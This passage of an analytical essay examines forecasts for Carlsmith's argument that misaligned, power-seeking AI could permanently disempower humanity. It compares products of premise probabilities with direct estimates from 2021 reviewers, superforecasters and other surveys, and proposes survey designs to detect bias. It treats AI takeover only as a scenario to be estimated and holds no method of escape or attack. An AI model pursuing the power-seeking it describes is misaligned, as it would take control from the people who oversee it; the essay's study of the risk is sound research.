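| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% | 1.49 |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% | 1.05 |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 30% | 1.00 |
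| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% | 1.00 |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.99 |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% | 0.91 |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 2% | 0.88 |

The median gap is 0.99 and the geometric mean is 1.02. These figures are almost no evidence that multiplying Carlsmith's premises leaves the result unbiased, because seven of the nine stated figures are the product rounded to one or two digits. The gaps of 0.91 and 0.88 also come from rounding, so they aren't evidence that those reviewers found their products too high. Levinstein's 12% is slightly above a rounded product, but by too little to suggest a separate judgment.

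Independent judgments would be very unlikely to match the products this closely. Suppose a person's overall judgment typically differs from the product by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, which is about the noise to expect from six slightly uncertain steps. Any one gap would then have about a one in five chance of being as close to 1 as these eight are, and the chance of at least eight out of nine being that close would be less than one in 10,000. Thorstad's figure also looks like a calculation, because it is one in five million, and few people can intuitively distinguish that from one in 500,000.

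Lifland's and Thorstad's estimates show that a gap near 1 is weak evidence that a chain is good. Their products differ by a factor of more than a million, so at least one must be very far from the probability that the evidence supports, yet their gaps are 1.00 and 0.91. Because the holistic figures were derived from the products, any six numbers would have given a gap near 1.

Aschenbrenner's review contains a possible error that the test could not detect. He thought most misaligned systems would be only subtly misaligned, so people might lose power to them without a catastrophe. He gave Disempowerment 20% and explained that he was mostly counting catastrophic cases. He then gave 50% to Catastrophe, the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. If he had already left the non-catastrophic cases out of the 20%, the last step should have been close to 100% and the product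 about 1%. He noticed that the two steps overlapped and said his views didn't fit the framework well there, so he may have allowed for some of this. But because his overall figure came from the product, any double discount would have lowered both, leaving the gap at about 1.

### The gap Garfinkel didn't report

Garfinkel later commented under the *Reviews* post that the 0.4% had surprised him, and that at the time he would have predicted something "closer to a couple percent". If that means 2%, his gap would have been about 5 instead of the 0.99 in the table. He was sympathetic to the idea that the number of steps had biased his result downwards, even if the argument does require all of them.

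This is better evidence of a real gap than anything in his completed form, but he recalled the prediction after seeing the product, and "a couple percent" is vague. He also didn't say whether he would have predicted 2% for the chain event alone or for power-seeking catastrophe by any route.

He would have had to change his step estimates substantially to reach 2%. He disagreed with Carlsmith most about Alignment Difficulty, which he put at 15%, but replacing that with Carlsmith's 40% brings his product only to 1.1%. He also found it hard to judge High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, because $1 trillion of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would have preferred to skip the first and estimate disempowerment directly. His estimates for the two steps imply a 15% chance that both occur. Merging them would have brought his product to 2% only if it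 had raised that chance to 74%.

The holistic figure might have been no easier to judge than the individual premises. Garfinkel wrote that he did not firmly grasp the report's central hypothesis, because he was unsure which outcomes would count as permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith thought the overall probability of disempowerment was less ambiguous than the premises. For a reviewer who disagrees, multiplying the premises' probabilities is a natural choice, since he would otherwise have to directly estimate the probability of something he can't picture clearly.

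The reader who admitted to anchoring was similarly surprised, but at the high end of the range. That reader expected roughly 65% to 85%, which is 1.3 to 1.7 times the 50% or so that the steps gave. Part of the gap may come from a route to disaster that the steps left out. The reader's main objection was that a dangerous system could cause a disaster while its developers were still testing it, before anyone had decided to deploy it.

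### What Kokotajlo's 65% refers to

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, is the only one of the nine whose overall figure clearly differs from the product of his probabilities. His probabilities were 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 43.5%. His overall figure was 65%, which is 1.49 times the product.

The product and the holistic figure may not be estimates of the same event. The question on the form covered scenarios in which all six premises hold, but Carlsmith lists the answers under a broader heading, the overall probability of doom by 2070, and notes that reviewers didn't necessarily calculate them from the premises. Kokotajlo commented under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic" than the product, for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy. His comment doesn't establish which event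 he meant, because Yudkowsky uses that term both for assigning probabilities that are too low to the steps and for neglecting other ways to reach the outcome.

On Kokotajlo's numbers, omitted routes seem to explain only part of the difference, at least if the 65% is for power-seeking catastrophe. To explain all of it, they would have to add 21.5 percentage points. Most of the power-seeking risk outside the chain should come from cases in which APS systems become feasible but either Incentives or Alignment Difficulty is false. Those cases have a probability of 25% on his numbers, so catastrophe would have to follow in 86% of them, slightly more than the 84% he implies for cases in which both premises are true. Omitted routes could explain more if the 65% also covers misuse and other kinds of AI catastrophe.

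Suppose at least some of the gap is between estimates of the same event. He couldn't close the whole gap by changing one step, because even 100% for Alignment Difficulty, his lowest number, would bring the product only to 58%. If Timelines stayed at 77%, the other five steps would need to be about 97% each to reach 65%, compared with a geometric average of 89% in his answers. Someone who expected AI systems to be hard to align and governments to respond badly might find 97% reasonable, but the 65% estimate doesn't show that it is.

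It would also be circular to use Kokotajlo's gap as evidence that chains come out too low, since he went above the product partly because he believed they do. Carlsmith, summarizing Kokotajlo's objections, lists another reason, which is that people should defer at least a little to those who are more pessimistic. Deference can raise the overall figure without changing the probabilities assigned to the steps. If someone started at 43.5% and gave a quarter of the weight to people who put the risk at 95%, the result would be 56%. A coherent forecaster would raise the step probabilities to match, but failing to do so is different from misjudging how the premises are related.

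### Soares and Wallace

Soares's answers don't belong in the table because he used three premises instead of six. Their product was 77%, which he found "a bit too low". Carlsmith lists Soares's overall figure only as above 77%, so Soares's gap is somewhere between 1 and 1.3.

His two reasons affect different parts of the gap. Scenarios that don't fit the premises raise the route ratio, while the multi-stage fallacy would raise the same-event gap. If the fallacy here means failing to condition later steps on earlier ones, it can't explain much. His first probability, 85% for Timelines, has no earlier step to condition on, and the other two are already at 95%. Raising both to 100% would increase the product from 77% to 85%, a factor of 1.1 in probability or 1.7 in odds. Any larger gap would have to come from omitted routes or a higher probability for Timelines.

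The philosopher David Wallace gave no probability for Catastrophe. His other five numbers multiply to 1.7%, and his overall figure was 2%. Any value above about 88% for the missing step would give a product that rounds to 2%, so he may also have got his overall figure by multiplying, but we can't tell from his answers. The second anonymous reviewer skipped Alignment Difficulty and gave several answers only as upper or lower limits. Those limits put the product below 0.0005%. This is consistent with the reviewer's overall figure of less than 0.001%, but it is too imprecise to calculate a gap from.

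### Carlsmith's doubts about the whole argument

Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises aren't pure estimates of each step either. The argument as a whole seemed to him to describe "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that visions of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with, including his friends and colleagues, already worried about it. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" such considerations into his probabilities for the premises.

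Carlsmith didn't say how large this adjustment was, but a moderate one would be hard to see in the individual premises. Suppose the doubts halved his overall estimate, and he spread the reduction evenly over the first five premises. Before the adjustment, his probabilities would have been about 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, followed by 95% for Catastrophe, for a product of about 10%. A critic who examined each premise on its merits would find the published numbers slightly too low and might blame the multiple-stage fallacy, even though Carlsmith would have lowered them on purpose for reasons that don't concern any one premise.

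A direct estimate from Carlsmith would presumably include the same doubts, which would bring it closer to the product. He also tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions of the argument in his appendix, so the three-premise version isn't an independent check on the six-premise one, even though both come to about 5%. He recognised this limit, noting that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

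The adjustment also makes Carlsmith's numbers harder to reuse. A reader who takes the 5% and then reduces it because detailed predictions usually fail would count that doubt twice. Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, but by accepting three of Carlsmith's probabilities, he may also have accepted a correction for the influence of Carlsmith's worried friends.

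## Superforecasters' premises and direct estimates compared

The 2021 reviewers mostly multiplied their own answers, so their totals couldn't show whether multiplying had misled them. In 2022 and 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review Carlsmith's report. It also asked them whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly. The FTX Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

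### Two rounds of forecasts and a new question

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, listed in the published table as ten AI experts and 11 non-experts, worked through the six premises individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another's views and change their answers, with final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the individual probabilities from the first round and the group medians from the second.

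The survey was very similar to the one the 2021 reviewers completed, but its final section had an extra question. Forecasters read a short explanation of how the multiple-stage fallacy might make their product too low, then had to say whether that product differed significantly from a direct estimate and, if so, in which direction. The direct estimate was for catastrophe in worlds where all six premises are true, so any difference would be a same-event gap.

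The wording could have influenced the answers. Forecasters read about a bias that makes products too low, but not about any bias in the other direction. They also had to imagine what direct estimate they would have given, after already giving probabilities for the steps.

Carlsmith's post doesn't tally the answers, and the table of forecasts has no column for them. This omission matters because the answers could reveal gaps that don't show in the totals. A forecaster could report the product as the total and still think a direct estimate would have been higher, much as Garfinkel did when he commented on his 0.4%.

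### The individual gaps

Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a numerical probability for each of the six premises and for all six being true. The table compares their direct estimates for all six with the products of their premise probabilities.

| Forecaster | Chained product | Stated total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert 4 | 0.0071% | 5% | 700 |
| AI Expert 9 | 0.41% | 15% | 37 |
| AI Expert 10 | 0.0049% | 0.1% | 21 |
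| Non-expert 9 | 0.050% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| AI Expert 5 | 0.16% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| AI Expert 8 | 0.0000018% | 0.000002% | 1.1 |
| Non-expert 4 | 0.38% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Non-expert 11 | 0.29% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Non-expert 7 | 0.50% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| AI Expert 7 | 0.80% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| AI Expert 3 | 7.8% | 7.7% | 1.0 |
| AI Expert 6 | 0.041% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| AI Expert 1 | 0.000010% | 0.000009% | 0.9 |
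| Non-expert 5 | 0.23% | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Non-expert 2 | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |
| AI Expert 2 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Twelve totals match the product, apart from rounding and other very small differences. Five are higher and one is lower. Excluding AI Expert 2, whose product is zero, the median gap is 1.02 and the geometric mean is 2.3. The geometric mean falls to 1.07 without the three largest gaps.

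Most of these forecasters probably multiplied their step probabilities to get their totals, as the 2021 reviewers did (AI Expert 8's total is one in 50 million), so the twelve matches are not evidence that the step probabilities were sound.

Rounding matters more here than it did for the 2021 reviewers because many of the totals are tiny. A total of 0.1%, if rounded to one decimal place, could be from 0.05% to 0.15%. Non-expert 9's product is 0.0501%, which rounds to 0.1%, so this forecaster may have no gap.

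AI Expert 10's gap is hard to interpret for a different reason. This forecaster answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the answers because the double entries were distorting the medians. But multiplying the averaged answers generally gives a different result from averaging the two products. If one set of answers had every probability as high as the averages allow, the average of the two products would be 0.03%, about six times the figure in the table. If the 0.1% total was also really 0.05% before rounding, the gap would be a factor of 1.6 instead of 21.

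Non-experts 1 and 6 are the clearest remaining cases of a total that differs moderately from the product. Non-expert 1's total of 5% is 1.8 times the product, and raising Disempowerment from 20% to 36% would close the gap. The total also matches Carlsmith's well-known 5%, so anchoring might explain it. Non-expert 6 had a product of 16% and a total of 12%. Omitted routes can't explain a total that is lower than the product. Non-expert 6 gave both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures 100%, and lowering each to 87% would reduce the product to 12%, as would lowering Disempowerment from 20% to 15%. The two gaps are in opposite directions and neither is much larger than ordinary noise, so they provide little evidence about whether there is a general bias.

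The other three forecasters' answers don't give a usable gap. Non-expert 3's total was "less than 1%", which is consistent with the product of 0.012% but also with a number 80 times larger. Non-expert 8 gave no answer for Alignment Difficulty. The original data listed this forecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01%, but Carlsmith replaced those entries with vaguer ones that he thought better matched the written review. Non-expert 10's total was "20% or around 0%", against a product of 0.0002%. This forecaster also gave 20% as the probability of Catastrophe given the other five premises, so they may have been unsure whether the total should be conditional on those premises.

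### Two totals that repeat a step

Their answers suggest that AI Experts 4 and 9 may not have understood every question as intended. If they had, their gaps of 700 and 37 would be strong evidence that decomposition leads to underestimates.

| Premise | AI Expert 4 | AI Expert 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 90% |
| Incentives | 72% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 70% | 95% |
| High-Impact Failures | 7% | 40% |
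| Disempowerment | 5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 10% |
| Stated total | 5% | 15% |

AI Expert 4's first four probabilities multiply to 2.4%, so they are inconsistent with a 5% chance that all six premises are true. This isn't the strict test for the conjunction fallacy, because the 2.4% is a product and not a direct judgment. AI Expert 9's first five probabilities multiply to 4.1%, well below the stated 15%.

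Both totals equal the same forecaster's entry for Disempowerment, possibly because these forecasters gave unconditional probabilities for the late steps. AI Expert 9 may have meant a 40% chance of high-impact failures by 2070 and a 15% chance of disempowerment overall. The probability of disempowerment given those failures would then be 15% divided by 40%, or about 38%, which is close to Carlsmith's 40%. Multiplying by 15% instead would make the product far too low.

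This explanation doesn't fit perfectly. If all the late entries were unconditional, AI Expert 9's total should have been 10%, the entry for Catastrophe. AI Expert 4's 6% for Catastrophe would also be higher than the 5% for Disempowerment, even though catastrophe in the chain requires disempowerment. Either forecaster might instead have treated the total as the chance of disempowerment. AI Expert 4's 5% also matches Carlsmith's total, so anchoring is another possibility.

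If the late entries were unconditional, the gaps would shrink to ratios of about 0.8 for AI Expert 4 (5% ÷ 6%) and 1.5 for AI Expert 9 (15% ÷ 10%). Using unconditional numbers in a chain is an extreme form of the insufficient updating that Yudkowsky worried about, but these two forecasters may have misread the survey's instructions. Asking them afterward what each percentage meant could have distinguished the two errors.

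### Why the group medians point both ways

Many readers will see only the group medians, which seem to tell a different story in each round.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
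| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In September 2022, the superforecasters' median direct estimate was about a third of the product of their median premise probabilities, as if the chain had made catastrophe look too likely. By May 2023, it was nearly five times the product, as if the chain had made catastrophe look too unlikely. These ratios compare group medians and don't measure any individual's consistency, so they don't show that discussion replaced one bias with another.

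Multiplying a group's median estimates for each step can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' individual products. Suppose three forecasters each give 1% to one step of a three-step chain and 90% to the other two, and each picks a different step for the 1%. Each forecaster's product is 0.81%, and if they are consistent, their direct estimates are 0.81% too. But the median for each step is 90%, and the product of the three medians is 73%. The group's median direct estimate would therefore look 90 times too low, even though no forecaster had made an error.

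The opposite can also happen. If each forecaster gives 90% to one step and 10% to the other two, and the 90% step again differs from person to person, every forecaster's product is 0.9%. But the median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 0.1%. The group appears to have a gap of 9, even though every forecaster is perfectly consistent.

The September data contain something like the first pattern. Many of the superforecasters gave a very low probability to at least one step, but not always to the same one. Non-expert 2 gave 5% to Timelines, AI Expert 8 gave 0.001% to High-Impact Failures, and AI Expert 1 gave 0.1% to Disempowerment. Most of these low answers don't show up in the medians. Among the 18 forecasters with usable numbers, the median of the individual products is 0.20%, less than a quarter of the 0.89% in the table. Their median total is 0.25% (rounded to 0.3% in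 the published table). This is 1.3 times the median product, so the September medians were wrong even about which of the two is higher.

Carlsmith notes the difference between 0.2% and 1% in the May results, but he gives only medians for that round, so the same check isn't possible. The May group also included people who hadn't answered in September, which could move a median without anybody changing their mind. In September, for example, nine forecasters gave Catastrophe 50% or less, nine gave it 95% or more, and only two were in between, so adding three people with answers of 50% or less would have cut the median from 76.5% to 50%. Carlsmith considers this premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, largely a matter of ethics, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

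The medians are more useful for finding where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. In May the group's medians were above his estimates on each of the first three premises and far below them on each of the last three. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they failed to condition on earlier steps, because that error affects the late steps most, but also if they expected a trillion-dollar accident to provoke an effective response. Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' arguments hadn't moved him much, although their low numbers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

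### The separate 6% estimate

The superforecasters also answered some broader questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median probability for existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070, was 6%. That question differs in almost every respect from the one behind both the 0.21% from the May medians and their 1% total. The 6% is 29 times the first figure and 6 times the second, but these ratios don't compare estimates of the same thing.

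| | Total for the six premises | Separate AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | APS systems | AGI |
| Condition | None; the total includes the chance that APS systems never become feasible by 2070 | AGI exists by 2070 |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| Outcome | Permanent disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a drastic reduction in humanity's future potential |
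| Cause | Misaligned systems seeking power | Loss of control of AGI |
| Necessary steps | All six premises, including strong incentives, hard alignment and over $1 trillion of damage | None apart from AGI and the loss of control |

The condition alone makes a large difference. The group gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the unconditional probability of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200 is 40% × 6%, or 2.4%, which is 2.4 times the total for the six premises. Multiplying two medians is only a rough guide here too. The later deadline could explain much of the remaining gap. The group gave AGI only a 12% chance of existing by 2043, so 70% of the chance of AGI by 2070 falls between 2043 and 2070. A catastrophe that took a few decades to develop would often happen after 2070, and the 2200 deadline would include it.

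The definition of the technology has the opposite effect, because catastrophes caused by APS systems that fall short of AGI would count towards the 1% but not the 6%. In May the superforecasters put the chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070 at 80%, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two numbers are compatible because the thresholds differ, though he leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a difference. The questions differ in too many ways for the 6% to serve as a direct estimate of the chain event.

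### Averaging chained estimates

Different ways of combining people's answers can produce a large apparent gap even when nobody makes a direct estimate. Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), posted under the username Froolow, argued that the usual way of averaging had made the risk look too high. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about premises adapted from Carlsmith's, but without Carlsmith's 2070 deadline for catastrophe. Multiplying together the group's average probability for each premise gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

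Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Bates converted each product to odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability), took the geometric mean, and converted the result back into a probability of about 1.6%.

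The products are often low because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that. The argument is correct about the typical product, but it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is equally low.

Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to deserve a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. In the median case, three steps have each value and the product is 2.0%. The average product is higher, at 4.7%. This equals the average step probability, 60%, raised to the sixth power, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Independent uncertainty about the steps therefore makes low products common without lowering the average. If the same outlook decides all six steps, as for the forecaster torn between an optimistic and a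 pessimistic view of AI, the average product rises to 27%.

The average is the relevant figure for someone deciding how to act. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39% should treat it as 20%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 7%. One critic found the same problem in Bates's results, which gave a 7.6% chance that the true risk was above 35%. This possibility alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the average, more than the 1.6% headline estimate. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%.

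Bates regarded the geometric mean as a reasonable default but thought the whole distribution mattered more than any average. The precautions that make sense in a low-risk world may differ from those needed in a high-risk one. Some evidence suggests that the geometric mean of odds works well for combining different people's forecasts of one event. That is a good reason to consider it for pooling opinions, but most of the 5,000 products are not anyone's opinion, since each mixes answers from several people.

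The mixing can also break up correlations, because it pairs one respondent's pessimistic answers with another's optimistic ones. In reply to a commenter, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead. This nearly doubled the ordinary average, from 9.6% to 17.3%, and raised the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates still thought the correlations were too weak to overturn the main conclusion.

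The direction of the effect also depends on how the question is framed. If six conditions must hold for humanity to survive, the same procedure makes a typical estimate of *survival* lower than the average one, so catastrophe looks more likely. With the 30% and 90% values, the typical estimate of survival would be 2.0% and the average 4.7%.

The 1.6% and 18.7% figures come from the same answers to the same steps, and neither is a holistic estimate, so their ratio of 0.09 does not show that a chained product fell far below a holistic one. Bates also asked for an overall estimate and reports that it roughly agreed with the multiplied one. However, this compared group averages, which could hide large individual gaps in both directions, as the superforecasters' medians did.

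Newer panels could provide better data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses one candidate, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and published its fifth wave in February 2026. No known panel from 2025 or 2026 reports both a chained product and a direct estimate of the same AI catastrophe, although one may exist.

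## Tests that can separate the explanations

Researchers can test whether direct estimates or chained products are more trustworthy by comparing them on questions with known answers. Psychologists have done so since the 1970s, and neither method is consistently more accurate. Nobody knows the answer for AI catastrophe, but a better survey could still show which explanation fits a gap.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

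*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports the experiment most like an AI chain. In it, 36 people forecast real events. For compound events, Wright and colleagues compared each person's direct forecast with one calculated from that person's separate probabilities, including conditional ones. Neither kind of forecast was better calibrated or better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. The researchers had expected compound events to be harder to judge directly than simple ones, but found very little difference.

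They also found that coherence and accuracy were not closely related, so a forecaster with a gap of 1 isn't necessarily more accurate than one with a gap of 3. Correcting incoherent answers can still make them more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes a statistical method for doing this, called coherentization, which adjusts a person's probabilities until they obey the rules of probability.

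Another kind of decomposition did better than direct judgment. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher had business students answer 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. If B is the related event, the second method uses

P(A) = P(B) P(A|B) + P(not B) P(A|not B)

The estimates built from conditional probabilities were more accurate, and they changed less when students answered the questions again. But this formula takes a weighted average of the probabilities of A with and without B, and averaging partly cancels random errors. If B has a 50% chance and each conditional probability is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of the other, the result is typically off by about 7. In a six-step product, independent errors of a factor of 1.2 in each step typically grow to a factor of about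 1.6 in the result. The average also covers every route to A, because B either happens or doesn't, while a chain follows only one branch.

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived a formula for how the random error in a decomposed estimate depends on the judgments that go into it, and compared that error with the error in a direct estimate. The formula can show when a decomposed estimate should have less random error than a direct one, but the decomposed estimate can still be wrong if a bias pushes every step in the same direction.

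The largest differences come from experiments on quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 people either direct or decomposed versions of the same problems and found that decomposition helped most where people knew little. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested 280 people on ten problems. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

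| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
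| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six very large quantities and increased it for three of the four smaller ones. For the very large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the benefit as almost 20-fold because they subtract one ratio from the other.

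They argue that decomposition works when the whole is hard to judge, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. AI chains probably don't meet it either, since the superforecasters' answers for High-Impact Failures alone ranged from 0.001% to 100%.

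MacGregor and Armstrong also expected direct guesses to be too high for very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, but they didn't test any. If they are right, a direct estimate of a tiny risk would be less reliable than a decomposed one. This is hard to apply to AI because forecasters disagree about whether the risk is tiny. Decomposition would be the better method if the risk is near Thorstad's one in five million, but not if it is near Soares's 77%.

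Recent work with language models doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes an experiment in which models worked on subquestions as well as the main question, but the subquestions supplied background for the main forecast rather than probabilities to multiply. The researchers also gathered material for the subquestions two days later than for the main questions, so any benefit could come partly from fresher news.

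*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a method in which a model estimates a base probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant circumstance. With a base of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. If one circumstance triples the odds and another cuts them to a third, the forecast stays at 10%. Unlike adding steps to a chain, adding factors doesn't automatically lower the result, because a factor can be above or below 1. Ignoring links between circumstances can still bias the forecast.

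None of these studies tested a six-step chain leading to something that has never happened. People forecasting ordinary events have base rates for many of the steps and get regular feedback on their mistakes, while people forecasting AI risk have little of either for the later premises. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the size or direction of any bias in Carlsmith's chain, but they do count against assuming in advance that the direct estimate is correct.

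### Five changes to the survey

A survey can separate the explanations if they predict different answers to the same change in the questions. The table assumes that only one explanation applies in each column and that the steps of the chain support one another.

| Change | Omitted routes | Ignored links between steps | Shading towards 50% | Anchoring on the product | A story inflates the direct figure |
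|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the direct figure first, or ask a separate group | No change | No change | No change | Gap moves further from 1 | Gap may grow |
| Ask about the chain event and all routes separately | Gap for all routes only | Gap for the chain event too | Gap for the chain event too | Chain-event gap stays close to 1 | Chain event too high, perhaps higher than all routes |
| Merge six premises into three | No change | Product rises | Product rises | Direct figure follows the product | No change |
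| Show another group ways to survive, and ask for the chance of survival | Survival and catastrophe add up to 100% | 100% | 100% | Below 100% if the product is too low | Above 100% |
| Ask for the unconditional probability of a late step | Higher than the product up to that step | Almost equal to the conditional answer | Below the conditional answer, but both too close to 50% | No prediction | No prediction |

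**Asking for the direct figure first.** *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this order in interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 before naming events that would change it, so nobody had a product to anchor on. If a survey then asks for a chain, though, people may fit their steps to the direct figure.

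Separate groups avoid both kinds of anchoring but need many more people. Suppose individual estimates typically differ from the centre of their group by a factor of 10, which is less than the spread in the superforecasters' products. A survey would then need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold gap at the 5% significance level. If everyone answered both questions and the gap between a person's two estimates typically varied by a factor of 3, about 20 people would be enough. With separate groups, researchers should compare the median direct estimate with the median of the individual products, not with the product of the medians, which can create a gap by itself.

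The order might also matter for a reason other than anchoring. Students in Tversky and Kahneman's research made fewer conjunction errors when they had judged one of the parts beforehand, so a persuasive story may be more likely to inflate a direct figure given first. The direction of the change helps distinguish the two explanations, because removing an anchor can move the direct figure up or down, while a story should only raise it.

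The smallest change is to add one question, so that people estimate the probability of both the chain event and the outcome by any route. The two answers split the gap into the route ratio and the same-event gap, and also provide the strict test for the conjunction fallacy.

**Merging premises.** Suppose each of six steps has a correct probability of 90%, so the correct product is 53%. Forecasters shade every answer by moving it two-ninths of the way to 50%. A group that judges the steps separately will report 81% for each and get a product of 28%. A second group that judges the same chain as three pairs will get 41%, and a third that judges it whole will say 52%. The rise in the estimate as steps are merged reveals the shading, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

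But it doesn't show which version to trust. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 30%, the correct product is 0.07%. The same shading gives 0.17% with all six steps, 0.6% when they are merged into three and 11% when they are merged into one. Merging raises the estimate in both examples, but it moves the estimate closer to the truth in the first and much further from it in the second.

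One test is to ask one group for the probability of catastrophe and another for the probability of survival. If only the question is reversed, the answers will probably be complementary, as they were when Redelmeier's medical students gave estimates of survival and death in hospital that added up to 99%. To test the influence of a story, the first group has to read how catastrophe could happen and the second how people could avoid it. If the groups put catastrophe at 30% and survival at 85%, the total exceeds 100%, so at least one description has made an answer too high.

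One test is to ask forecasters for the probability of a late step on its own, as well as its probability given the earlier premises. On Carlsmith's numbers, Disempowerment has a 40% chance if the first four premises hold, but the chance that all five hold is only 5.4%. His unconditional probability for Disempowerment should therefore be at least 5.4%, and probably not much more, because there are few other ways it could happen. A forecaster who gives 15% both with and without the earlier premises either hasn't conditioned on them or has misread the question. AI Experts 4 and 9 in the superforecaster survey may have made one of these mistakes, and asking for the unconditional probability too would have shown it.

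Researchers could also use past forecasts to check for shading. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts were underconfident in their strategic forecasts. Making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the bias. Researchers could measure how much each AI risk forecaster shades ordinary predictions, then correct the premise probabilities and the direct estimate by the same rule. If the gap closed, shading would be a likely cause. The correction might not carry over, though, since someone may be cautious about elections and overconfident about AI.

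### Carlsmith's shorter and reversed versions

Carlsmith tried two of these changes himself, and the shorter and survival versions in his appendix all agree with his original 5%. If longer chains produce estimates that are too low, halving the number of premises should have raised his estimate.

The agreement is weak evidence, because he was trying to keep the versions consistent. With his 65% for Timelines and 35% for Alignment Difficulty, the last premise of the short version must be 22.6% to give the original 5.1%. Someone who knew the target and preferred round numbers might choose 20%, which gives 4.6%, or 25%, which gives 5.7%. Either result would seem to confirm the original estimate, even if that estimate was far too low.

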